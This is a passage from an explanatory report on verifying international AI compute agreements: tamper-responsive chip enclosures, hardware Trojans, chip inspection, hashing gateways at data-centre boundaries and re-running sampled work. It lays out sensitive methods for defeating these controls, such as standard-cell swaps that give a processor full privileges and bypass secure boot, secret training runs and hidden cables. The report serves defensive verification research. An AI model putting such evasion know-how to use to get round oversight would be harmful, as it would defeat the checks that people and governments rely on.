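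Erasure is sometimes incomplete. In one security module that had held the same master keys for years, about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values when the power came on, which was enough to recover the keys. Memory also keeps its contents longer when cold, so the better devices have temperature alarms.

Permanently disabling a chip makes it useless to the prover. Petrie and colleagues suggest blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses inside the accelerator, but the chip's designers would have to build in the fuses. A circuit that destroys the chip with excess voltage would be easier to add to existing hardware. In a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, Mehmet Sencan reported destroying a GPU with ordinary industrial components and argued that destruction gives a stronger guarantee than erasing keys.

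The drawback is that a false alarm means losing an accelerator. If each enclosure gives a false alarm once a century, a fleet of 10,000 loses 100 accelerators a year. Petrie and Aarne propose several independent sensors, any of which can trigger the response, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one. With ten such sensors per enclosure, each giving a false alarm once a century, the fleet would lose about 1,000 accelerators a year, or 10%. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most of these losses but make an attack somewhat easier.

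Shipping is a particular problem. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, and security modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay did not work when they arrived. The original flexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, suggests supplying power during shipment, as refrigerated lorries do, and adding a fail-safe that destroys the chip if the power runs out. The fail-safe would stop a prover from getting around the protection by waiting for the battery to die, but it could also destroy an honest operator's warehouse of spare chips.

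Erasing keys is therefore the better response for verification, where a false alarm leads to an inspection and some downtime. Destroying chips makes sense only if an agreement has to stop a prover who openly violates it.

### Cooling and the size of the enclosure

A security module can sit inside a solid block of epoxy because it gives off little heat. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and all of that heat has to pass through its enclosure.

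The enclosure wall could run between the chip and its cooler, but it would then have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Otherwise the enclosure has to contain the cooler too, and air or liquid has to pass through the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. Fast-moving fans would make that sensing less reliable. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside through a heat exchanger in the wall, so that no pipe would lead directly to the chip.

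The choice of size involves a similar conflict. A large enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip, and it can follow the standard dimensions of a server or rack. But the more accelerators it contains, the sooner one of them will need repair. The table assumes that each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year:

| Enclosure | Accelerators inside | Number in the fleet | Heat from the accelerators | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
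|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single board | 1 | 10,000 | 1.2 kW | 5% |
| Server | 8 | 1,250 | 9.6 kW | 34% |
| Rack | 72 | 139 | 86 kW | 98% |

An operator could leave a rack sealed and accept the failures. At this rate, about ten of the 72 accelerators would fail in three years, so the rack would need that many spares. Petrie and Aarne think failures would be easier to tolerate in NVIDIA's racks, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in the grids that link Google's chips, where one failure disrupts the routes around it. A large enclosure also gives an attacker more surface to attack and more accelerators for each successful break-in.

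An enclosure around the accelerator alone would not have stopped the 2025 memory attacks, which took keys from CPUs. If the attestation depends on the CPU's key, the enclosure has to contain the CPU and its memory too. A single-board enclosure also leaves the NVLink connections exposed, so the accelerators would have to encrypt that traffic. A sealed rack would contain both the CPUs and the NVLink connections.

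TamperSec, a start-up, says in a job advertisement that it is developing AI hardware enclosures with sensor layers, networks of conductive tracks and shielding, but gives no test results. Another team, listed in PL Network's directory, reports that it has demonstrated prototypes of open, tamper-proof computing hardware. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for accelerators that protect model weights even under physical attack. It also calls for shielded racks, though shielding mainly stops radio signals from leaking out and does not detect an intruder.

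O'Gara and colleagues note that nobody has extensively tested existing protections on high-performance chips like those used to train AI. They suggest starting with reprogrammable chips if accelerator makers will not cooperate.

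## Trusting the chip's designer and factory

Even a perfect enclosure would not protect against a flaw that the designer or the factory had already put in the chip. The verifier therefore needs to know that the design contains no hidden flaws and that the factory built the chip as designed.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit, and either side of a compliance check could benefit from one. A prover with influence over production could make the operation counter undercount the chip's work. The verifier's government could add a hidden way to read the prover's model weights or switch off its chips. Each side therefore has reason to inspect the chip, since neither will trust the other's assurances about it.

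### From licensed blocks to a finished package

Few companies make a chip from start to finish. A design house writes the chip's logic as code and licenses ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, from other companies. Software turns the code into a layout, a file that gives the shape of every transistor and wire. A factory uses the layout to make masks, the stencils for printing the pattern on the silicon. After fabrication, another company may test and package the chips.

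| Stage | What a dishonest party could do | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed blocks | Hide a function in a block | The buyer, if it gets readable code and audits it |
| Design | Weaken a check in every copy of the chip | Colleagues; outsiders too if the design is public |
| Layout and masks | Swap or add a few components | Anyone who compares the finished silicon with the original layout |
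| Fabrication | Change the doping of some transistors | Specialists with costly imaging |
| Testing and key installation | Keep a copy of the device's key | Probably nobody, since the chip is unchanged |
| Packaging | Substitute or add a die, the piece of silicon inside a package | Anyone who X-rays the package, if the die's size or wiring differs |

NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of Trojans mainly in design and manufacturing. Dorschel and colleagues point out that a single person with access to the layout file could insert a Trojan by swapping components, and honest staff would then reproduce the change on every chip. A hash can show that the file reached the factory intact, but not whether someone changed it afterwards.

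Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* describes how someone in the supply chain could steal the attestation key. If the factory writes the key into the chip, someone there could keep a copy. If the chip generates its own key, someone might extract it before the chip has its protections. Intel designs its processors, makes them and runs their attestation service, so users of SGX and TDX depend on one company for all three.

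A factory could also make more chips than its customer ordered. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) lists this threat alongside counterfeiting. The extra chips could go into a cluster that the prover never declares.

### Why engineers usually can't patch a hardware flaw

A flaw in silicon is part of the physical circuit, so the only complete repair is to replace the chip, which is much slower than updating software. Firmware can sometimes compensate, as AMD's microcode did for the faulty random seed instruction in its Zen 5 processors, but only if engineers know about the flaw and firmware controls the affected circuit. If a hardware Trojan is in the circuit that checks signatures or privileges, even a firmware repair is unreliable, because that circuit determines which firmware the chip accepts.

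Baker and colleagues expect on-chip verification to have irreparable flaws unless there is a major effort to prevent them. Such flaws could mean replacing millions of AI chips, which would take years, as would introducing accelerators with built-in guarantee processors.

### The case for several layers

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, developed a threat model covering design through manufacturing and compared the available countermeasures. Cankaya and colleagues list three of the attacks it covers: malicious licensed blocks, Trojans made by changing the doping, and swapping a die inside the package. Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough protection.

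An auditor who reads the chip's design code may find a hidden function in a licensed block but can't detect a change in doping made at the factory. An electron microscope can show whether a chip matches its layout, but not whether the layout itself includes something malicious.

Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks, with the most effort spent on the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. In a data centre with guarantee processors, it would probably be spent on those. They also propose neutral verification bodies, and ways for manufacturers to share data without revealing trade secrets. These measures would help because the industry shows outsiders very little, but rival states would first have to agree on who counts as neutral.

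Better records could be one of the layers. The industry association SEMI promotes traceability, which cryptographically links the records of successive manufacturing steps. An investigator could then see which companies handled a suspect batch and whether a step was missing. A dishonest factory could still sign a false record of its own step.

### Trojans made from standard cells

Designers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that come in a library for each manufacturing process. Dorschel and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could replace one cell with another that looks the same but does something different.

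They used electron microscope images that another team, led by Puschner, had published in 2023. The images show four chips from the back, made with processes known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, where smaller numbers mean finer features. Each type of cell has a pattern of bright dots called vias, which are vertical electrical connections. For each pair of cells with the same width but different functions, Dorschel and colleagues calculated

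similarity = matching vias / all vias in both cells

If 12 of 16 vias line up, the score is 0.75. The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for 28 nm. They also tried their method on the 2023 team's test, which had six swapped cells in each design:

| Process | Swaps found, 2023 method | Swaps found, new method | False alarms, 2023 method | False alarms, new method | Pairs with identical vias |
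|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | over 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 6 | 343 | 91 | 5 |

The new method found every swap in that test, but the 2023 team had not chosen the cells hardest to tell apart. Most of the lookalikes are logical opposites. An inverter flips its input bit, while a buffer passes it on unchanged. At 28 nm, some inverters and buffers have identical via patterns, so swapping them can invert a signal without any visible change.

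To show what an attacker could do with this, Dorschel and colleagues altered complete layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. Any program could then bypass secure boot and read secret keys. The researchers did not manufacture the altered chips.

Sharper images of the same kind would not reveal a swap between cells with identical vias. Removing layers from the front of the chip would expose some other lookalikes, but would show little or no difference between the identical pair at 90 nm. Electron microscopy that makes doping visible could distinguish some of these cells, but doing so for a whole chip would be expensive. Ordinary testing might catch this Trojan, because any program that tries a forbidden operation will succeed. A Trojan activated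 only by a rare trigger would be much harder to catch that way, but would take more swaps to build.

The remedy with the least overhead is to design the chip without the confusable cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

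This remedy assumes an honest design and an attacker who only swaps cells from the library. A factory willing to alter the doping, as in the random number generator Trojan, could get around it. Dorschel and colleagues expect more lookalikes in processes finer than 28 nm, which the leading AI accelerators use. A guarantee processor doesn't need to be as fast as those accelerators, so its designers could choose an older process that is easier to inspect.

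### Open designs and the chip in the server

OpenTitan, which Google started, and Caliptra, from the Open Compute Project, are open-source designs for roots of trust. Caliptra is a block for use inside larger chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) recommended open-source roots of trust for AI chips so that verifiers who distrust the designer could look for backdoors themselves. It reported that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD had agreed to integrate Caliptra.

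Outsiders can find weaknesses in a published design. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, used language models to examine the unit that receives configuration commands in NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator from NVIDIA. In simulation, the unit accepted all 31 test requests and forwarded 30 of them to other units without checking whether the sender had permission. This may be harmless if the surrounding chip filters the requests, and anyone can now check whether it does.

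Public code does not prove what is inside a particular chip. To get from one to the other, a verifier has to establish four things:

1. **The code has no hidden functions.** Reviewers can read it, test it and prove some of its properties mathematically.
2. **The layout implements the code.** Software can compare them, though the layout usually contains confidential cell designs from the factory.
3. **The silicon matches the layout.** Somebody has to examine finished chips.
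4. **The chip in the server came from the same production.** The verifier needs secure shipping or a way to inspect the chip where it is.

Attestation can't fill these gaps, because a chip with a Trojan can still report the correct firmware hash. Adding Caliptra to an accelerator also leaves the rest of the accelerator closed, including the circuits that count operations.

### Inspecting finished chips

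An electron microscope can image individual transistors, but the process destroys the chip. The verifier therefore has to examine some chips and rely on others. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, compares the alternatives:

| Method | What it shows | Does the chip survive? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Individual transistors | No | Inspectors can only use it on samples |
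| Ordinary X-rays | Size of the die, connecting wires | Yes | Silicon is almost transparent |
| X-ray ptychography | The pattern of transistors | Yes | It needs an X-ray source the size of a building |
| Infrared light through the back | Memory blocks and other large structures | Yes | It can't resolve single logic gates |

If a Trojan is in the masks, every chip has it, and one sample is enough as long as the imaging can detect the Trojan. If only some of the chips have been altered, the verifier needs more samples. If the prover has altered 1,000 of the 10,000 accelerators, enough to hide 10^25 operations, then by the sampling formula, destroying ten chips at random gives the verifier a 65% chance of finding an altered one, and destroying 30 gives a 96% chance.

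Sampling is far less useful against an attacker who needs only one altered chip, for instance to steal a model's weights. A sample of 30 chips would have a 0.3% chance of including it.

Sampling the guarantee processors would be cheaper if they are separate chips. Once they had the images, Dorschel and colleagues needed only about a day on a laptop to analyse the 28 nm chip, including two to four hours of manual review. The verifier should choose the samples after delivery and keep custody of them, since a prover could otherwise replace an altered chip with an unaltered one on the way to the laboratory.

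Infrared inspection avoids this problem because it works on a chip that is already on its circuit board. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so Huang could use modified consumer cameras to photograph chips through the back. The finest detail in the pictures was about one micron, which is too coarse to show individual logic gates at 28 nm, since these are about 0.8 microns tall. He therefore combines the pictures with self-tests. A Trojan could fake the results of a self-test, but if the test were well designed, the Trojan would need enough extra circuitry to show up in infrared.

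In 2026, Huang launched the Baochip-1x, which the FOSSi Foundation (2026) describes as a "mostly open" microcontroller, in a package suited to infrared inspection. One concern was that a designer could hide malicious code in a few extra kilobytes of memory that stay invisible to software until it sends a secret sequence. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) reports that even a home infrared setup would show any extra memory block. Huang thinks an infrared scan might miss a single row that a factory added to an existing block, but such a row would hide at most a few dozen bytes.

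Manufacturers have to plan for this kind of inspection. In slides for a congress of the CCC, a German hacker association, Huang explains that the back of the chip must be bare silicon, and that the heavily doped silicon Intel uses scatters too much light. On an accelerator, inspectors would also have to remove the cooler.

### Chips that engineers configure after manufacture

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with logic that engineers can configure after it leaves the factory. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee processor's checks on one. Auditors could read the configuration, and the chip's regular structure should make physical changes easier to spot. Engineers could also vary the layout of the circuits without changing what the circuits do, so a factory would not know where to put a Trojan that targets a particular function.

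An FPGA still contains fixed circuits, including those that load the configuration, and a Trojan in those circuits would work however the rest of the chip was configured. The verifier also needs evidence that the device loaded the configuration the auditors read. Cost is another drawback. Huang built Precursor, a device that holds his passwords, around an FPGA, which makes it much more expensive than a dedicated security chip would, according to bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*.

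### Three processors and a vote

Petrie and Aarne also propose buying guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and comparing the results. With three processors, any two can outvote the third.

Suppose the fleet has performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Processors A and B report this correctly, but C contains a Trojan and reports 0.9 × 10^26. The majority result shows a violation, and the disagreement tells the verifier that one of the processors is faulty or dishonest. The table shows what an attacker could achieve by controlling only C:

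| Attacker's aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Certify a false count | Fails as long as A and B work and agree |
| Halt permitted work by voting against it | Fails, but would succeed if the rule required all three to agree |
| Halt work by jamming shared wires or setting off the tamper response | Succeeds if C has access to them |
| Leak the prover's data | Succeeds if C can send data out |
| Copy an attestation key that all three hold | Succeeds if C can send the key out |

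Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several processors may make sabotage by one of them more likely. If one of three processors breaks down, the other two can also deadlock at one vote each.

The vote protects against a Trojan in one chip, but not against a mistake in the program that all three run. If rival manufacturers license the same circuit block or use the same factory, one Trojan could control two votes. The circuit that counts the votes also needs protection, though it can be simple enough to inspect thoroughly.

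No vote can stop C from copying a key that it holds. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, solve this by never putting the whole key in one chip. Each chip chooses a secret number, and the private key is the sum of these numbers:

x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

The chips first commit to their public contributions with hashes, as in the coin flip, and then calculate the matching public key together without revealing their shares. All three chips have to take part in signing, and a thief who controls two of them still doesn't have the key.

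If each chip independently has a probability *p* of being compromised, the chance that at least one of *k* chips is honest is

1 − p^k

If three chips come from different suppliers and each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is uncompromised is 99.9%. The true figure is probably lower, because a state that has infiltrated one supplier is likely to have tried the others.

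Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 security chips and measured a signing overhead of less than 1%. Their chips sign anything an authorised computer sends them. For compliance, each chip would have to check the operation count itself before adding its part of the signature. One compromised chip could then block all attestations by withholding its part, though it could not forge any.

### A root of trust in the package

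Many advanced processors consist of several dies, called chiplets, on a shared silicon base, or interposer. This interposer is unrelated to the circuit boards of the same name used in the memory attacks. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) propose making the silicon base the trusted part. A trusted factory would produce it with an older process, such as 65 or 90 nm, while the chiplets could come from anywhere.

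The chiplets can communicate only through the base, where small circuits check each memory request against a list of permissions and block any that aren't permitted. The base also labels each request with its sender, so one chiplet can't impersonate another. On a 64-core processor design, checking the messages that keep the chiplets' copies of memory consistent slowed standard benchmarks by about 4% on average. Programs that often fetched data from outside their own core's cache slowed down more.

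Williams and colleagues did not test an AI accelerator, whose memory traffic is much heavier. The base also can't monitor what happens inside a chiplet. It could stop a malicious chiplet from reading another chiplet's keys, but not from miscounting its own operations.

They think a trusted domestic factory could realistically make the base. Under a treaty, however, a factory in one state would be foreign to the other, so the two sides would need a factory they could both supervise. That should be easier to arrange for a 65 nm process than for the most advanced chips, which only a few factories make.

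## Verification without a processor both sides trust

Two rival states might both trust a simple chip made in a factory they supervised together. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, doubts that a similar arrangement would work for accelerators. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft, Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build complex processors that rival states can both trust. Each side would instead rely on chips it made itself and check what the other side's chips send out.

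History partly supports this view. Cankaya points out that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both parties to a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Rival states might still accept a common chip for a modest agreement, or after years of joint production, but they could use a scheme that needs no common chip without waiting for that.

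### A parallel from warhead inspection

Under a disarmament treaty, inspectors might want to confirm that a warhead is genuine before its owner dismantles it. The owner can't let them learn how the warhead works. An instrument could measure the warhead and display only an agreed part of the result, but then both sides would have to trust the instrument's electronics.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes an instrument built without software or programmable parts. It has about 500 components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test on a bench. A neutron beam passes through the object, and the circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows. Only 15 components carry the full signal from the detector. In a test, the instrument distinguished highly enriched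 from depleted uranium with a significance of six standard deviations.

To guard against a rigged instrument, the inspectors could supply *n* copies and let the host take apart all but two. If exactly two copies were rigged, the chance that both survived would be

2 / [n(n − 1)]

or about 2% for ten copies. A single rigged copy would survive 20% of the time, and the host would then have to notice that the two remaining instruments behaved differently. Kowitt and colleagues tested simple metal plates, not objects shaped like warheads, and left the authentication of the detector and cables to later work.

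A data centre handles far too much data for a circuit like this. The equivalent is to leave the digital work to chips that only one side has to trust and keep the shared parts simple enough for both sides to inspect.

### Hashing traffic at the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues apply this idea in their gateway, which hashes everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A user's request to an AI model would pass through it as follows:

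1. The request arrives, and the data centre removes the encryption that protected it on the way.
2. In the gateway, a component called the warden standardises the format and timing of the packets, the small units in which networks send data. Where a field has to be random, the warden uses values from a coin flip between the two sides.
3. A hash processor hashes the contents of each group of packets.
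4. The accelerators produce an answer, which leaves through the gateway and goes through the same treatment.
5. The hashes travel to the verifier along a separate optical fibre.
6. Both sides store the hashes and the times at which they received them. The prover also stores the requests and answers.
7. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover sends the matching data to a secure facility, which hashes the data again and compares the results.

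The verifier has to trust the hash processor, because a dishonest one could leave out traffic. The prover's concern is that the hash processor might send the verifier confidential data along with the hashes. An optical splitter on the fibre addresses this by giving the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, which the prover checks against hashes it recomputes from its own data. The splitter has no software. In the simplest type, two glass fibres are fused so that some of the light crosses from one to the other.

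The prover also passes the hashes through its own forwarding device, which sends them on at controlled times. The verifier might suspect this device of altering the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the device's output back to the hash processor for comparison.

| Component | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | The verifier | The prover recomputes the hashes and compares them with its copy |
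| Forwarding device for the hashes | The prover | The hash processor compares what it sent with what the device passed on |
| Two random number generators | Each side relies on its own | Both sides commit to their numbers before revealing them |
| Warden | Neither side has to trust it | Both sides watch its output through splitters |
| Splitters, one-way optical parts and cabling | Both | Both sides inspect them |

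The size of the groups affects privacy, storage and the amount of data to check. Suppose each hash covers a group of 150 packets, and each packet carries one token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. If the prover sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70, the group contains all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the prover has to supply both answers to explain the hash. Smaller groups would mean less data to check for each challenge but more hashes to store.

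If the groups were too small, the verifier could guess their contents and check each guess against the hash. A model typically chooses each token from only about 200,000 possibilities, and the rest of a packet may be predictable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing 100 packets together.

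Storage is affordable even under pessimistic assumptions. For 100,000 GPUs answering users at full speed, the prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing roughly €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

### Trust in glass, cables and guards

In this design, each side trusts a different processor, but both must trust the optics, the wiring and the control of the building. If the prover ran an extra fibre out of the site, the record would be incomplete even if every hash were correct. If it replaced a splitter with a device that contained a chip, the verifier could no longer be sure that the traffic it hashed was the traffic that left the site.

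Optical parts are much easier to check than processors. An inspector with a microscope can confirm that a splitter is only glass. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to swap, so that inspectors can take any of them to a laboratory without notice.

Securing the building takes more effort. Cankaya calls for continuous monitoring of everyone who enters, the devices they touch, the cables of the monitoring equipment and the outer perimeter. Sensors would also check for unexpected radio or sound signals from the servers. A prover could build a copy of the whole installation and practise attacks on it in secret, but would still have to get past every layer of the real one undetected.

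### Re-running a sample of the work

A matching hash proves that the prover supplied the data that crossed the boundary, but not that the declared model produced that data. A prover could run a forbidden model and attribute its answers to a permitted one.

Cankaya and colleagues leave this check to a separate facility, and the low-trust overview describes one. It would contain at least three small clusters, built from different hardware and software and cut off from outside networks. The prover would trust one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last. All three could fit in as few as three server racks. A check would go like this:

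1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to challenge, through a fibre that carries data in one direction only.
2. The prover supplies the matching data, a description of the work and the settings needed to repeat it.
3. Each cluster hashes the data and compares the result with the recorded hash.
4. Each cluster repeats the computation and compares its output with the recorded output.
5. Each cluster tests the work against the rules, for example by checking that the model is on an approved list.
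6. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the facility releases the result to both sides.

If the prover can't supply data that matches the hash, it fails the check. If the re-run produces a different output, the cause is less clear, because the prover may have lied about the work, recorded a setting wrongly or had a hardware fault. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate such cases. Otherwise a cheating prover could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, or the agreement could collapse over a real one.

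According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), this kind of replicated computing needs only one honest participant among several, but nobody can verify the result on their own. A state with no cluster in the facility would have to trust the participants.

Repeating AI work at a reasonable speed requires accelerators, which are too complicated for even one side to secure fully. Cankaya therefore puts a small, simple processor in charge of each accelerator. This controller passes on the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed output, so that the accelerator can't simply copy it. The controller then compares the two outputs itself. The method could still miss a flaw that made the prover's accelerators and the one in the facility give the same wrong answer, which is possible if both came from the same manufacturer.

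Researchers also disagree about where the facility should be. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build and secure together. Cankaya would put the clusters inside the prover's site so that confidential data never leaves it, even encrypted. But a facility at each site would give the prover many more places to guard against leaks, and the verifier's machines there would handle model weights and customer data.

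### Work that sends nothing out

Re-running samples tests only the work the prover declared. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 accelerators in the running example declares a 200-day run and says the chips were idle for the other 89 days. A secret run in those 89 days could reach 3.1 × 10^25 operations without sending anything across the boundary, so the gateway would not detect it. If the operator later sent out the model's weights, the gateway would record them, and the operator would have no permitted work to explain that traffic.

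Cankaya suggests two further checks. The first is to re-run work to see how heavily it used the accelerators and their memory, and so how much capacity was left for anything else. In the second, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and asks for randomly chosen pieces under a tight deadline. If the machine answers correctly and in time, its memory has no room for a hidden model. Repeating this check at intervals, with the disks included, would erase the progress of a secret run.

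Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. The deadline for answering has to be short enough to expose a server that fetches the answers from another server. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### Why exact repetition is difficult

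Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Accelerators may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling at once. This changes the results slightly, which can change the token a model chooses and therefore the rest of the answer. A verifier who accepts only exact matches would accuse honest provers, but tolerating differences could let some cheating go undetected.

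Cankaya proposes that the prover record everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the last changes from moment to moment. Software can then imitate the original chip's arithmetic on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using an emulator not yet designed for speed. Cankaya and colleagues also cite software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that makes a large commercial model's arithmetic repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. Both cases concern inference, but the limit in the running example applies to training, where a verifier would have to repeat steps that spread across thousands of chips.

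Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the facility. They show cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs, so the verifier's machines would not have to process the prover's data. However, they are slow. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that rate, 100 such chips would take just under seven hours to produce 3,000 proofs. That is practical for an audit, but these proofs use whole numbers and do not yet reproduce an accelerator's rounding.

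### What the design leaves open

Nobody has built and tested the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Most of the components exist. Germany's main stock exchange uses similar devices to record and timestamp its traffic, and other researchers have built a warden that runs at 100 gigabits a second. However, none of this equipment has had to withstand attacks by a state that owns the building where it is installed.

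The design also assumes that no other connection leaves the site, which the gateway itself can't confirm. Some hidden channels would remain even in the monitored traffic.

An undeclared data centre would have no gateway, so the verifier would have to find it by other means, such as satellite images.

Monitoring training may require equipment on the links between accelerators inside the data centre, as well as at its boundary. In the research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that monitoring the boundary would initially cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, and monitoring internal optical links about 0.2–1.5%. Internal traffic is so heavy that the equipment would probably record only random samples. Many of the shortest links are copper, which a splitter can't divide, so monitoring them would require at least a year of preparation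 and help from the companies that make the switches or signal-boosting chips.

### On the chip or outside it

The table compares mechanisms inside or beside the accelerator, such as TEEs and guarantee processors, with monitoring at the boundary.

| | On or beside the chip | At the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitting | TEEs are already in some chips; new mechanisms would take years to spread | Perhaps several months of focused work, according to Harack and colleagues |
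| Privacy | The chip can release a single signed conclusion | Only hashes leave the site, but the prover has to store its traffic and open samples to the facility |
| Enforcement | A suitable chip can halt forbidden work | The gateway collects evidence; cutting the connection would not stop the accelerators |
| Inspectors | They check enclosures and chip lists from time to time | They have to monitor the site continuously |

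The difference in speed is the strongest argument for the boundary, although Harack and colleagues acknowledge that many questions about deploying it at scale remain unanswered. The difference in inspections is smaller than it looks, because a state could probably defeat today's best enclosures, so a verifier who relied on signed reports from the chips would also want guards or cameras around them.

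The chip has a clearer advantage in enforcement, because without it all 10,000 accelerators would keep working after the prover expelled the inspectors and disconnected the gateway.

Harack and colleagues suggest running both kinds of mechanism in parallel because they depend on different roots of trust. A prover with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report, but it can't change the hashes that the verifier has already received. The prover's accelerators still count their operations even if it uses a secret cable to get data past the gateway. If each mechanism missed 20% of violations and their failures were independent, both would miss the same violation only 4% of the time.

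Their failures would not be fully independent. A prover with unsupervised access to the building for one night might copy keys and lay a cable. Neither mechanism covers an undeclared site, and an operator would have to handle false alarms from both. The two can also interfere with each other. If accelerators encrypt their traffic all the way to the user, the gateway can only hash the encrypted version, and the prover has to save the encryption keys so that the facility can read the data later.

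The two are still complementary, because the gateway can't count operations and a chip's signed count doesn't show whether the operator also used other machines in the building. A verifier could begin with the boundary and the TEEs in existing chips, then add guarantee processors as new accelerators arrive.

Lucid Computing, a company that sells verification technology, plans to test a system that compares TEE attestations, signed power readings and network measurements with the operator's declared jobs. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a setup of two servers with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be public even if they are bad.

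Such tests are overdue, since nobody has begun systematic attacks on the re-running of AI work, according to an assessment by the engineering firm Amodo Design that Lucid relays. Lucid also says that its own system is not "treaty-grade" and that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. One of its targets is to estimate computation from power readings to within 10%. For a fleet that performs 10^26 operations, a 10% error is 10^25 operations, which is the EU's threshold for a single model.

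## How much security domestic rules and treaties need

The protection a verifier needs depends on what the prover can spend on cheating and how much it fears being caught. Lucid says its own system is too weak for a treaty, but such a system may still be good enough for a regulator checking a company.

### From a company to a state that walks out

Petrie and Aarne describe how three kinds of prover would attack flexHEG hardware. A company under domestic regulation has to worry that its employees will talk, so it would probably involve only a few trusted people. It would favour methods it could explain away, such as exploiting a firmware flaw and claiming not to have known about it. If inspectors visit at random, it can tamper with only as many chips as it could plausibly report as lost.

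A state that secretly evades a treaty can assign hundreds of specialists to the work, and it may also have helped design the hardware. Petrie and Aarne imagine an enclosure with a hidden weakness to one type of laser, or an interlock with wiring that lets signals leak between circuits under certain conditions. But the state still has to hide all this from inspectors and foreign intelligence services.

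A state that openly abandons the treaty doesn't need to hide its tampering, so it can assign thousands of experts to find one method of attack and then repeat it on every chip. If a team needs a day for each chip, and half the chips destroy themselves in the process, a hundred teams would get through the 10,000 accelerators in the running example in 100 days. The remaining 5,000 chips would then need 579 days to perform 10^26 operations, so even an unreliable tamper response would give other states time to react.

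| | Company under domestic rules | State secretly evading a treaty | State openly leaving a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People it can use | A few trusted employees | Hundreds of specialists | Thousands of specialists |
| What it fears | Whistleblowers and prosecution | Exposure by inspectors or foreign intelligence | Retaliation, and chips that stop working |
| Likely methods | Firmware flaws, ambiguous rules, a few "lost" chips | Flaws planted in the design, copied keys | A bypass that works on every chip |
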